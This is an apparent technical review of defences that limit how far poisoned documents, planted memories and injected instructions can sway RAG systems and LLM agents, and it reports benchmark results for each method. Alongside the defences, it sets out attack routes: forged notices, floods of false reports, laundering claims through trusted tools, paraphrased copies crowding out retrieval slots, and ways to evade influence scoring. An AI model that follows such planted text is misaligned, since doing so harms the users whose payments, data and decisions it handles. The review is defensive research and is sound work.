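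PRA-RAG did better in tests than its certificate suggests. On MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions, with Vicuna 7B and one poisoned passage, it answered 68% of questions correctly, with an attack success rate of 1%. Ordinary RAG answered 35% correctly, with an attack success rate of 33%, and RobustRAG answered 40% correctly, with a rate of 7%. Averaging accounts for part of the benefit. When the system instead gave Mistral the three chosen passages as text, the attack success rate on Natural Questions rose from 1% to 9%.

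With the newer GPT-5-mini, attacks succeeded 0% to 9% of the time across three datasets and four kinds of attack, and accuracy ranged from 41% to 59%. Tan and colleagues report no undefended results for that model, so these figures don't show how much the defence contributed. They had to turn the averaged embedding back into text with Llama 3 8B, because GPT-5-mini accepts only text.

With Mistral 7B, PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question for eight passages and 68 seconds for sixteen. Checking only a random sample of 200 sets reduced the 68 seconds to 11. Tan and colleagues measured 27 seconds for RobustRAG, but Xiang and colleagues had measured less than two seconds for short answers, so computing times from different papers are hard to compare.

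### Votes with noise

Privacy researchers have built similar systems, but to keep answers from revealing what any one document contains. They use differential privacy, which limits how far one record can multiply the probability of any output. In *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024) give separate batches of documents to copies of the same model. The copies vote on each token, and the system adds random noise to the selection.

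Every vote uses some of the privacy budget, so the budget can run out before the answer is complete. When asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, the system wrote "The Great Gatsby is a" and stopped. An improved version first checks whether the votes agree with the token that the model would choose without documents. If they do, it outputs that token and uses almost none of the budget, which leaves more for words such as "novel". At a budget of about ε = 10, it gave better answers than a model without documents.

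*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that counts keywords, as RobustRAG does, but over 80 documents. It releases the top keywords only if the lowest-ranked of them leads the next keyword by more than two votes. As in the ten-page vote with one replacement, changing one document can lower one count by 1 and raise another by 1, so a lead of more than two guarantees that the same keywords stay on top. Whether a question passes this test could also reveal something about the documents, so the system adds noise to the test. If the test fails, the model answers without any documents.

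Tang and colleagues' system improved answers only slightly. Without documents, Llama 3.2 3B scored 21.67 on Natural Questions, on a 0-to-100 scale of how well an answer's words match the reference. The system raised this to 22.55 at ε = 2 and 25.18 at ε = 8, but brought no improvement at ε = 1. They didn't test it against planted documents. At ε = 8, the formal guarantee would let one document multiply an output's probability by about 3,000, which is little protection against an attacker. An ordinary vote guarantees that one document can't change the answer only when the lead is large. Differential privacy gives a weaker guarantee, but it holds for every question.

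A document's influence can also build up over many questions. In *PRIVATE-RAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that applying Koga and colleagues' method afresh to each question might need a total budget of about ε = 1,000 to give useful answers. They instead gave each document its own budget, which shrinks only when the system retrieves that document, and answered hundreds of questions at about ε = 10. The system stops using a document once its budget is gone. As a defence against poisoning, this would limit the total effect of one planted document. But the most useful honest documents would run out of budget first, and an attacker could ask questions designed to use up their budgets.

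### When the majority is wrong or silent

Suppose the regulator widened the recall this morning, and only one of the ten pages reports it. The nine older pages outvote that page, just as they would outvote a forgery. If the nine don't address the question, they abstain and the notice wins by one vote to none, but a forged notice would win in the same way. ReliabilityRAG prefers high-ranked pages only to break ties, so this doesn't help the lone notice against nine pages that agree. A system could give trusted sources more votes, as Shen and colleagues suggest. But the regulator's page would need more votes than the other nine combined to win, and anyone who broke into the regulator's website would then control the answer.

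Voting, like DP-Fusion, has difficulty with answers split across pages. If the recalled batch numbers are on one page and the heater's own number is on another, the runs on both pages should answer "I don't know". ReliabilityRAG gives several documents to the model at the end, but by then it has discarded these two. Larger groups help only if both pages fall into the same group. If ten pages are in random order, the chance of that is one in nine for groups of two and four in nine for groups of five, and groups of five leave only two votes.

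The effect on accuracy for such questions varies by method and model. In Tan and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA without an attack, RobustRAG raised accuracy from 55% to 57% with Mistral but lowered it from 55% to 44% with Vicuna. PRA-RAG lowered it to about 50% with both. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking a complicated question into simple ones and voting on each. The agent would first ask for the heater's batch number and then ask whether the recall covers that number. If the first answer were wrong, the second vote would be useless, however large its majority.

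Some questions, such as which space heater is best, have no single right answer. Honest reviewers disagree, and ReliabilityRAG would keep the largest group of reviews that agree and discard the rest. Shen and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect when several well-ranked groups disagree, then present each view or ask the user what they meant.

Finally, hostile documents may outnumber the honest ones that contain the answer. RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls to zero when five passages in ten are hostile. Shen and colleagues tested up to four hostile documents in ten on a version of RealtimeQA that they edited so that every honest document contained the answer. With four hostile documents at the bottom of the ranking, ReliabilityRAG answered correctly about 52% of the time and RobustRAG about 26%.

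Real search results are less favourable. In the unedited data, the correct answer appeared word for word in only 26% of the documents retrieved for a RealtimeQA question, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA. Some of the other documents may have worded it differently, and many were only short extracts. But if two or three of ten pages support the correct answer and the rest cast no vote, an attacker needs only three or four pages to win, and false identities make it easy to add more.

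## How can a cap be applied to what an agent remembers?

Voting limits how much a hostile page can affect one answer, but an agent with long-term memory can carry the page's claim into later tasks. Suppose the agent reads the forged recall notice while comparing heaters and saves a note that the recall has ended. A month later, the user asks it to order a second heater. The agent finds the note in its memory, but the nine pages that contradicted the notice are no longer in its context, so it can't count them against the note.

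### A planted note comes back as the agent's own knowledge

An injected instruction on a web page works only while the page is in the context, whereas a poisoned memory can keep working after one successful write. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways for outside text to enter long-term memory. A page can contain an instruction to remember something. The developer may have given the agent a standing instruction to save whatever looks relevant. When the context fills up, the agent may summarise it and keep the summary. Some agents also save a completed task as a reusable procedure, including any step an attacker inserted.

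Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. On average, 34% of attacks on OpenClaw and 67% of those on HERMES planted a note in the agent's memory. A planted note affected a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Part of the difference arises because HERMES loads its saved notes into the context at the start of every session, while OpenClaw looks them up only when the model runs a search.

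Screening text before saving it helps little if the text is an ordinary false statement. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, planted false statements in an agent's memory, such as a claim that the user had 15 Spotify playlists when the true number was 20. These statements made up 1.2% of the memory and cut the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%. A four-stage filter that worked well against injected instructions blocked none of the 360 planted statements, because detecting them would have required having the right answers to compare them with.

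### Nous: a probability for each fact

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes Nous, a memory that stores probabilities instead of notes. For each attribute of each thing it tracks, such as the recall status of a heater, Nous keeps the possible values and their probabilities. A language model extracts claims from incoming text in a fixed form, for example "heater, recall status, ended". Ordinary code then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and logs the change with the text that caused it.

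Each report has a reliability between 0 and 1, the probability that its source gives the true value. If the list has n values, Nous divides the remaining probability equally among the n − 1 wrong ones. Comparing the reported value with any one alternative then gives

likelihood ratio = reliability × (n − 1) / (1 − reliability)

With two values, a report with a reliability of 0.9 has a likelihood ratio of 9.

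The Bayesian update is useful only if reliability varies between reports. On part of LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, every report had the same reliability, and a rule that kept the newest value did about as well as Nous. Singh therefore had a language model score each claim's reliability by its wording. Phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" lowered the score, and "confirmed" raised it. Nous then found the current value in 100% of invented scenarios with contradictory statements, compared with 67% for keeping the newest value and 90% for a language model that read all the statements. But Nous scored 0% in another set of scenarios, where the false statements were the confident ones.

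Attackers can write confidently too. When Singh phrased false claims in an authoritative style, their average wording score was 0.96. Nous therefore also gives each channel, such as the user's messages or the open web, a provenance rating, and sets

reliability = min(provenance rating, wording score)

Confident wording can't raise a report above its channel's rating, though hesitant wording can still lower it.

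### Why fifty false reports do no better than one

Singh simulated an attacker using false reports to overturn a belief supported by four trusted reports. The false reports arrived on a channel with a provenance rating of 0.2. The table shows the attack success rates for four ways of updating, each based on 400 trials.

| Method | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the newest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
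| Follow the majority | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Set reliability by wording alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cap reliability by provenance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row follows from the formula. With two candidate values, Nous in effect treats a source rated below one half as usually wrong. A reliability of 0.2 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, so each report that the recall is over divides the odds of that claim by four. Fifty reports therefore move the agent further from the attacker's goal than one does.

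When the rating is above one half, every false report helps the attacker. If each of the four trusted reports has a reliability of 0.9, together they favour the truth by 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. At a rating of 0.55, a false report has a likelihood ratio of 1.22, but 50 of them multiply to about 23,000 and overturn the belief. At 0.52, 50 reports multiply to 55 and fail, but 110 would succeed. Singh found that the defence failed above about 0.55, but by this arithmetic it fails at any rating above one half if the attacker sends enough reports.

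The safe rating also depends on the number of possible values, n, because a report makes its value more probable once the report's reliability exceeds 1/n. With six values, a rating of 0.2 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.25, so a flood of reports can again shift the belief. Nous adds a value to its list whenever a report mentions a new one, so an attacker might be able to weaken the defence by first inventing a few values. Singh's flood did not test this because it involved only one false value and one true value.

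### What the low rating does to true reports

A report on a low-rated channel also lowers the agent's belief in the reported claim, even when the claim is true. With two possible values and a rating of 0.3, the report's likelihood ratio is 3/7, or 0.43. When Singh sent true corrections through such a channel, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the scenarios with the most false statements. If the regulator widened the recall and the agent learned of it only from the open web, each page reporting the change would make the agent less inclined to believe it.

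The formula even lets an attacker discredit a true claim by repeating it. The four trusted reports favour "the recall stands" by 6,561 to 1. If seven web pages rated 0.2 correctly repeat that claim, each divides the odds by 4. Together they divide the odds by 4⁷, or 16,384, so the agent now considers it more likely that the recall is over. Raising every rating below 1/n to exactly 1/n would prevent this, but those low-rated reports would then have no effect, so the agent would still learn nothing from the true ones.

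Interpreting the rating differently would let the agent learn from such reports, but the number of reports would then matter. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, where an unreliable source reports at random, a rating of 0.2 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and 22 false reports would outweigh the four trusted ones. Nous resists any number of false reports from low-rated sources because it assumes that these sources are wrong more often than chance, which is a strange assumption to make about the whole web.

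Singh acknowledges that the tests were synthetic and that the experimenter assigned each channel its provenance rating, so Nous did not have to work it out. One test simulated the belief updates, and the other used a small coding assistant working on one software project. They show that the arithmetic can hold off a flood when the ratings are correct, but not whether a deployed agent could obtain correct ratings.

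### Laundering a claim through a trusted source

An attacker can also get a false claim onto a highly rated channel. For example, a product-information tool that the agent trusts might read the hostile page and repeat its claim. If Nous gives the claim the tool's rating, the attack success rate returns to 100%, both in Singh's simulation and in the coding assistant. If the claim keeps the rating of the page it came from, the rate falls back to 0%. This requires taint tracking, which means labeling untrusted data and keeping the label attached through every tool and summary. Singh showed its effect in the tests but left a working implementation to future work.

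An agent can launder a claim without any outside tool. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that many agents save short rewritten notes instead of the original text. The rewriting can remove the suspicious wording and the record of the source while keeping the part that triggers an action. The paper proposes a non-amplification rule, under which a note never has more authority than the material it is based on.

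*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) builds such a cap into a system called TMA-NM. Code outside the model assigns each item a trust level based on the channel it arrived through. A summary inherits the lowest trust level among its sources. A tool's output inherits the lowest level among the data the agent passed to the tool, so the code doesn't need access to the tool's internals. A value from an untrusted item, such as a bank account number, can determine a payment only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact payment, no matter how many web pages repeat the number.

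Louck checked every reachable state of a small formal model, with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and found none in which laundering led to a forbidden action. In tests with eight frontier models, laundering succeeded up to 68% of the time against other defences and never against TMA-NM. The guarantee holds only if the channel labels are correct. If an attacker has already corrupted a trusted tool's database, the tool's output is still labelled as trusted, which is one reason for requiring two sources. TMA-NM also blocks only actions with consequences, so a false note can still affect what the agent tells the user.

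### EB-MAS: a bound on each change of belief

Nous limits what a report counts for and then lets Bayes' rule decide how far the belief moves. A system by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, limits the movement itself. In this system, EB-MAS, a language model reads each message and proposes a change to the strength of a stored belief. Other code traces the evidence to its origin. It holds back a proposal whose evidence it can't trace or whose evidence quality is below a minimum. Otherwise it allows the change up to a bound B in either direction:

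B = η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r)

accepted change = max(−B, min(B, proposed change))

The designer chooses η (eta), which sets the overall scale. Q is the quality of the evidence, from 0 to 1, and combines how well it supports the claim, how reliable and independent its sources are, and whether it fits the rest of the record. The agent's uncertainty about the claim before the update is u. The risk that the message is manipulative, r, is judged from signs such as urgency, pressure from authority, emotional framing and unsupported repetition.

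Suppose the claim that the recall has ended starts at a strength of 0.10, and the forged notice leads the model to propose 0.77, a change of 0.67. With η at 1, Q at 0.4, u at 0.3 and r at 0.5, the bound on the change is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.14, so the strength rises only to 0.24. For a genuine notice on the regulator's website, Q might be 0.95 and r 0.05. With η and u unchanged, the bound would be 0.63, and the strength could reach 0.73.

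The attacker has some control over r. A forged notice in calm official language might bring r close to zero, which would double the bound to 0.28. The bound also applies to the strength itself, not to its log-odds, so if the strength is a probability, a change of 0.14 could raise a claim from one in a million to 14%. KL limits have the same weakness with improbable claims, but it is worse here.

The factor (1 − u) is hard to justify because it lets the same evidence move a settled belief further than an open one. With η at 1, Q at 0.9 and r at 0, a belief with an uncertainty of 0.1 can move by up to 0.81, but one with an uncertainty of 0.9 can move by only 0.09. Under Bayes' rule, evidence generally moves an open belief further. A likelihood ratio of 9 raises a probability of 50% to 90%, while evidence of the same strength against a belief held at 99% lowers it only to about 92%. At u = 1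 the bound is zero, so an agent that knows nothing about a question can't learn the answer unless something else reduces u first.

Q and r already allow for doubtful evidence and manipulative messages, so the factor seems unnecessary as a precaution, even though an agent with no settled view may be easy to deceive. It would make more sense to shrink the bound when the agent is unsure what the message means. EB-MAS already records a separate number for this, the model's confidence that it extracted the claim correctly.

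### The four-round test

Li and colleagues tested EB-MAS on sequences of four messages. Some attacks used several sources that shared one origin, and some repeated the same persuasion from one origin. Others used a trusted source that gradually changed its meaning, or built up more belief than the evidence supported. The legitimate sequences matched the attacks in their apparent number of sources, level of support and stated reliability. GPT-4o-mini decided whether to authorise each update, and the defence then decided whether to save it.

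| Defence | Unsafe updates saved, out of 240 | Legitimate updates blocked, out of 219 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of verified origins | 24 | 0 |
| Classifier trained on provenance | 20 | 10 |
| EB-MAS without the shared-source and cumulative checks | 74 | 0 |
| Full EB-MAS | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row matters most for a cap. Li and colleagues removed two checks together. One detects when several sources share an origin, and the other compares the total change in a belief with all the evidence for it so far. Without them, EB-MAS saved as many unsafe updates as an agent with no defence, so the rest of the system, including the limit on each update, blocked none of them. The limit may have made some of those updates smaller, which a count of saved updates would not show. But four changes of 0.14 add up to 0.56, so a limit on each update still allows a large error unless something also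 limits the total.

Li and colleagues removed both checks at once, so their test can't show how much each contributed. All 20 unsafe updates that got past the provenance classifier came from the trusted source whose meaning drifted. This suggests that a record of past changes catches unsafe updates that a check on the source alone misses.

The perfect score rests on only 74 attacks, because the agent had already rejected the other 166 of the 240. With no failures in 74 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 5%. Li and colleagues also chose attacks of the kind the two checks look for, and didn't test forged provenance. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and a newer model might authorise fewer of these updates or fall for different ones. In an earlier test on 400 attacks through tools and memory, EB-MAS reduced the success rate from 6.5% to 0%, but a simple list of trusted tools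 did the same.

### Agreement among memories

A system can also compare memories with one another, much as RobustRAG compares documents. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) retrieves several memories for each request and has the model reason from each one separately. It drops a memory if the reasoning from it differs too much from the rest. It saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson" and checks the agent's later plans against these lessons, so that one mistake doesn't become a precedent for the next.

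Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard on an agent that manages health records. It reduced the attack success rate at the retrieval stage from 100% to about 2%. The rate for the whole task fell less, from 100% to 36% with GPT-4o-mini and one retrieval method, and to 13% with another. With a small Llama model, retrieving eight memories instead of two lowered the attack success rate for the whole task from 42% to 4%.

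These results assume that poisoned memories are rare. In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) attacked A-MemGuard with paraphrased copies of the same false memory. On GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 36% of the time with three copies and 68% with five. The system retrieved four memories per request, so five copies were enough to fill all four places.

### Limiting what a memory may be used for

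SAFE-Mem itself makes no attempt to judge whether a memory is true. It limits what the agent may use the memory for. Each stored claim has a kind, which can be (from least to most binding) a description, an attribute, a preference, a rule or a permission. It also has an authority, which is the most binding kind that its source is entitled to establish. The agent may use the claim only up to

level = min(kind, authority)

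This has the same form as the reliability rule in Nous. A web page can establish only a description, so if a page contains a claim that the user has approved purchases from a certain shop, the agent can report that the claim appears there but can't treat it as approval. The user can raise a claim's authority by explicitly asking the agent to remember it.

Li, Kang and colleagues compared several defences on the attacks that Dash and colleagues had collected. An attack counted as successful if the agent's answer endorsed the planted memory or acted on it. The last column shows how often the agent later answered correctly when the user had explicitly asked it to remember something, as a range over the four models.

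| Defence | GPT-5.6-terra | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Qwen3.8-Flash | Requests remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 49.8% | 10.9% | 41.1% | 72–80% |
| A-MemGuard | 13.1% | 41.0% | 7.1% | 18.7% | 56–74% |
| TMA-NM | 2.7% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2–10% |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6% | 6.2% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 83–86% |

TMA-NM stopped slightly more attacks than SAFE-Mem on three of the four models, but it made the agent forget nearly everything the user had asked it to keep. Most of those requests came with outside material, and this version of TMA-NM withheld every memory derived from such material. SAFE-Mem labels each sentence separately, so it can keep the user's own words at full authority. It also resisted repetition better. When the attacker used paraphrased copies, between 5.6% and 7.5% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded.

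SAFE-Mem does not cap how strongly an agent believes a false fact. Li, Kang and colleagues exclude attacks that use a false statement without claiming any authority over the user, and the forged recall notice is one such attack. They suggest combining SAFE-Mem with defences that judge the content of a memory.

### Limiting how much space a memory may take

A limit on the total size of the memory forces the agent to choose which notes to keep. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, built a system called CURATOR for agents on small devices. It scores each note by

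(estimated value − λ × estimated harm) / size in bytes

and keeps the notes with the highest scores. The harm estimate rises if a note is irrelevant to the agent's usual tasks or has a doubtful origin, and λ (lambda) sets how much harm counts against value.

With four poisoned notes per run and a 3-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was 75% when the agent kept everything and 0% with CURATOR. The smaller memory did not cause the drop, since two simpler methods that discarded notes by age or last use also cut memory from 287 kilobytes to 107 but left the rate at 75%. Removing CURATOR's check on origins also raised the rate back to 75%, because attackers write poisoned notes to look useful, so the notes score well on value. Attackers who disguised their notes as the agent's own succeeded up to 30% of the time with fifteen notes.

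The check on origins also looks for text that resembles an instruction. CURATOR accepts an outside note that doesn't resemble an instruction and hasn't repeatedly reinforced itself, so the plain false statements that Karunanidhi planted might pass.

Karunanidhi proposes a more direct cap on how many retrieved memories may come from untrusted sources. Lowering the rank of untrusted memories had not worked well, because a small penalty made no measurable difference and a larger one shut out all untrusted memories, including true ones. If at most one of four retrieved memories could be untrusted, five copies of a falsehood could fill only one place, and a true report from the web could compete for it. Karunanidhi has not yet built or tested this design.

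## Does limiting influence stop injected instructions from steering an agent's actions?

Limits on votes and memories take effect before the agent decides what to do. A guardrail on actions checks an action, such as a payment, after the agent proposes it, and intervenes if a web page influenced the action more than the user's request did. In tests, these guardrails stop most injected instructions. They also stop many actions that users asked for, because a legitimate action can depend just as heavily on outside text.

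### Scoring what drove an action

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, score a piece of text X by how much it raises the log-probability of the action Y that the agent has proposed:

score of X = log P(Y | full context) − log P(Y | context without X)

The KL divergence used earlier to measure influence averages this same difference over every possible output. CausalArmor computes it only for the proposed action, once for the user's request and once for each tool result, and divides by the number of tokens in the action. It flags a tool result if

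score of the tool result > score of the user's request − τ

With τ at zero, the default, CausalArmor flags any tool result that outweighs the user. A higher τ makes it stricter.

Suppose a hostile page tells the agent to send the user's card details to an outside site, and the agent would do so with probability 0.5. Without the page, the probability would be one in a million, so the page scores 13.1 nats before the division by length. Without the user's request, the probability would still be 0.4, so the request scores only 0.2, and CausalArmor flags the page. Now suppose the agent proposes to buy a heater, with probability 0.9. That probability would fall to 0.001 without the user's request and to 0.3 without the most useful shop page. The request scores 6.8 and the page 1.1, so the purchase goes ahead.

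CausalArmor checks only actions with serious effects, such as sending, writing or executing something. Commercial models often don't expose their probabilities, so a smaller open-weight model (Gemma 3 12B) calculates the scores. When a tool result scores above a threshold, another model rewrites it to remove instructions and keep the facts. CausalArmor also deletes the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the original text, and the agent then chooses its action again. CausalArmor doesn't limit the influence of text that scores below the threshold.

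Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with injected instructions. Averaged over models and attacks, the attack success rate was 0.29%, or 1.75% if the agent kept its old reasoning. In DoomArena, a harder benchmark, an attacker follows the conversation and writes tailored instructions into a shop's product catalogue. There CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 89% to 4%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 74% to 71%. PIGuard, a classifier trained to spot hostile text, reduced the attack success rate almost as much, but the agent completed only 55% of ordinary tasks.

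Kim and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that an attack succeeds over T steps:

P(attack succeeds) ≤ T × M × e^−(β + γ)

Here M is the number of malicious actions available, β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action when it has no outside text, and γ measures how much more the cleaned text supports the right action than a malicious one. With 20 steps, ten malicious actions and β + γ equal to 10, the bound is 0.9%. But γ is positive only if the clean-up worked, so the proof assumes that the clean-up succeeds even though an attacker would try to defeat it. Kim and colleagues also warn that an attacker could spread an instruction over several pages so that no page scores highly, or use a copy of the scoring model to design text that the model scores too low.

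### Running the agent again on weakened text

Removing a page also removes its facts. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to keep the facts and remove only the text's power to direct the agent. A separate model rewrites each tool result. It first turns code-like structures into plain sentences, then turns direct address into reported speech, so "Forward this file" becomes "According to the page, someone ought to forward this file." An optional third stage weakens any reasons the text gives for acting.

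AttriGuard then gives the agent the rewritten results and the record of its real past actions, and has it choose its next action again. If this second run produces the same tool call with the same details, the original call goes ahead. If it uses the same tool with different details, a judge model checks whether the original call still fits the user's task. If it doesn't use the tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

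The quantity that AttriGuard approximates is

control potency = KL(P ‖ P₀)

where P is the agent's distribution over its next tool calls, and P₀ is what that distribution would be if outside text could supply facts but could not steer. No rewriting separates facts from steering perfectly, so nobody can compute P₀ exactly. The test of whether a call survives is a rough substitute.

None of four standard attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against AttriGuard across four models. He et al. excluded 62 of the 944 attack cases as beyond AttriGuard's scope, including those in which the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed more ordinary tasks with AttriGuard than without it (67% versus 58%), but Llama 3.3 70B completed fewer (54% versus 60%). AttriGuard also increased the average task time on Gemini from 11 seconds to 32.

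With only the first stage of rewriting, 12% of attacks on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded, and with two stages none did. Having the agent work from the rewritten text all the time also stopped every attack, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 71% to 62%, because rewriting damages details that the agent needs.

### Replaying a step four ways

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replays each step in up to four versions without carrying out any action. Two versions contain the user's request. The other two instead ask the agent whether the outside text is an attempt to control it, and require it to quote the passages responsible. In each pair, one version keeps the original outside text and the other removes the quoted passages.

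AgentSentry raises an alarm if removing those passages, but keeping the user's request, makes both the proposed action and the action the passages called for disappear. It also tracks the results over three successive steps to catch text that takes control gradually. After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned text. When Zhang and colleagues made the agent stop instead, the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 92% to 55% in one set of tests. No attacks succeeded in either case.

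In the main tests, none of 949 attacks succeeded on any of three models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max), so the true success rate for attacks like these is probably below 0.4%. The agents completed an average of 76% of user tasks under attack, though ordinary tasks took about twice as long as without the defence. Zhang and colleagues also tested the two earlier guardrails. The table gives the range across the three models.

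| Guardrail | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack | Harmless tasks in which it intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | 12–13% | 48–56% | 45–66% |
| AttriGuard | 2–7% | 68–75% | 21–26% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 72–82% | 2–5% |

CausalArmor and AttriGuard did much worse here than in their designers' tests. Zhang and colleagues used different models and a newer version of AgentDojo with more attacks, and designers usually tune their own system more carefully than rival systems. An independent comparison would be more informative. AgentSentry was weaker on longer tasks, in which hostile text could take effect up to 24 steps later or pass through the agent's memory. On these tasks, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded against it, compared with 37 against CausalArmor and 71 against AttriGuard.

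### A legitimate lookup must have influence

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, object that knowing what influenced an action doesn't tell you whether the user authorised it. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay Alice but doesn't give her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The result must decisively influence the payment. If the number has eight digits, a blind guess would be right one time in 100 million, so removing the lookup would lower the log-probability of the correct payment by about 18 nats. That is more than the 13 nats by which the hostile page in the earlier example raised the log-probability of the agent sending out card details.

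The payment to Alice is still legitimate, because the user chose her and the tool only supplied a detail. If a hostile page made the agent pay Mallory instead, Mallory's number might have exactly the same influence as Alice's. Measuring influence doesn't show which payment the user asked for.

Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases to separate the two questions. Each case kept the user's permission, the action and its intended effect fixed, and changed only whether the user or a legitimate tool supplied one necessary value. The cases covered payments, emails, calendar invitations and additions to a Slack workspace, with six of each. The researchers reconstructed CausalArmor's score from its published description and calculated it with Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B.

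When the tool supplied the value instead of the user, the score shifted towards "attack" in all 24 cases with both models. At a threshold of zero, this harmless change turned "allow" into "flag" in 20 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma. Among 29 consequential actions in harmless AgentDojo tasks, the user's request outweighed the tools in 75% of cases where the user had supplied the necessary value, but in only 17% of cases where the agent had to look it up. This may partly explain why CausalArmor intervened in about half of the harmless tasks in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

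The score does respond to real attacks. Changing the recipient from Alice to Mallory, with the number still coming from the tool, moved the score a further 0.53 towards "attack" on average with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. But the harmless change of source had already moved it more, by 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. No threshold separated authorised from unauthorised actions well. A threshold that never flagged an authorised action caught only 25% of unauthorised ones with Llama and 38% with Gemma.

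AttriGuard should handle Alice's payment better, because its rewriting keeps her account number in the second run. Ahad and colleagues tested it on 240 authorised and 240 unauthorised actions, and it blocked 47.1% of the authorised ones and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones. The 240 runs of each kind came from only 24 cases, so the difference could be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from blocking 36 percentage points fewer unauthorised actions than authorised ones to blocking 15 points more. Still, the test shows no sign that AttriGuard blocks unauthorised actions more often than authorised ones.

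The problem did not lie with the judge model, which blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls it reviewed and 66% of the authorised ones. But a call that exactly matches the second run skips the judge, and 138 unauthorised calls and 70 authorised ones skipped it this way. In those 138 runs, the agent proposed the unauthorised action even after the rewriting. Ahad and colleagues could not establish whether the conflicting text was the cause.

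Their live runs, in which agents worked through 14 tasks from start to finish, five times each, with outside text that conflicted with the user's request, are more favourable to AttriGuard. The unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. The outcome the user had authorised rose from 54% to 67%, although this increase could be due to chance.

The agent can continue its task after AttriGuard blocks an action, which helps explain why the live results look better than the counts of blocked calls. In 12 of the 13 runs where AttriGuard blocked the unauthorised action, the agent went on to do what the user wanted. All nine times it blocked an authorised action, the user didn't get the intended result. Asking the user to confirm suspicious actions might prevent some of these failures. He et al. suggest this for long tasks, where AttriGuard has more chances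 to raise a false alarm.

### Restricting what a document may decide

A designer can decide which inputs may direct an agent's actions before the agent reads any outside text. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with a fixed plan. One model turns the user's request into a short program, such as "find Alice's account number, then pay her $50". Another model, which cannot use tools, reads the outside text and fills in the missing values. Hostile text can corrupt a value but cannot add a step to the program. Ordinary code records where each value came from and checks that record before every tool call.

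Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) recount CaMeL's reported results in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used almost three times as many tokens. No injection of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. In the AttriGuard tests, CaMeL also stopped every attack, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash it completed only 38% of ordinary tasks, compared with 58% with no defence. Some of the drop in completed tasks is unavoidable, because a fixed plan doesn't suit a task whose next step depends on what the agent finds.

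A fixed plan also does little to stop poisoned evidence. If the plan includes the step "order the heater if the recall is over", a forged notice that the recall has ended can still trigger the order without adding any step.

Fides, another system from 2025, labels each piece of information by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and code checks the labels against a policy before each tool call. Such systems traditionally give any output the most restrictive label among its inputs, much as TMA-NM does for memories. This leads to what security researchers call label creep, where everything the agent writes after reading one untrusted page counts as untrusted, even if the page was irrelevant.

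*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) reduces label creep by measuring influence. The system first writes an answer using all the documents. It calculates how well the model would predict that answer from the trusted documents alone. If the prediction is almost as good, the system discards the untrusted documents, writes a new answer from the trusted ones and labels it trusted. With two labels, this takes one comparison, whereas testing every subset of ten documents would take about a thousand. In tests on agent conversations, the method gave a less restrictive label than the model's own judgement of its sources in more than 85% of cases.

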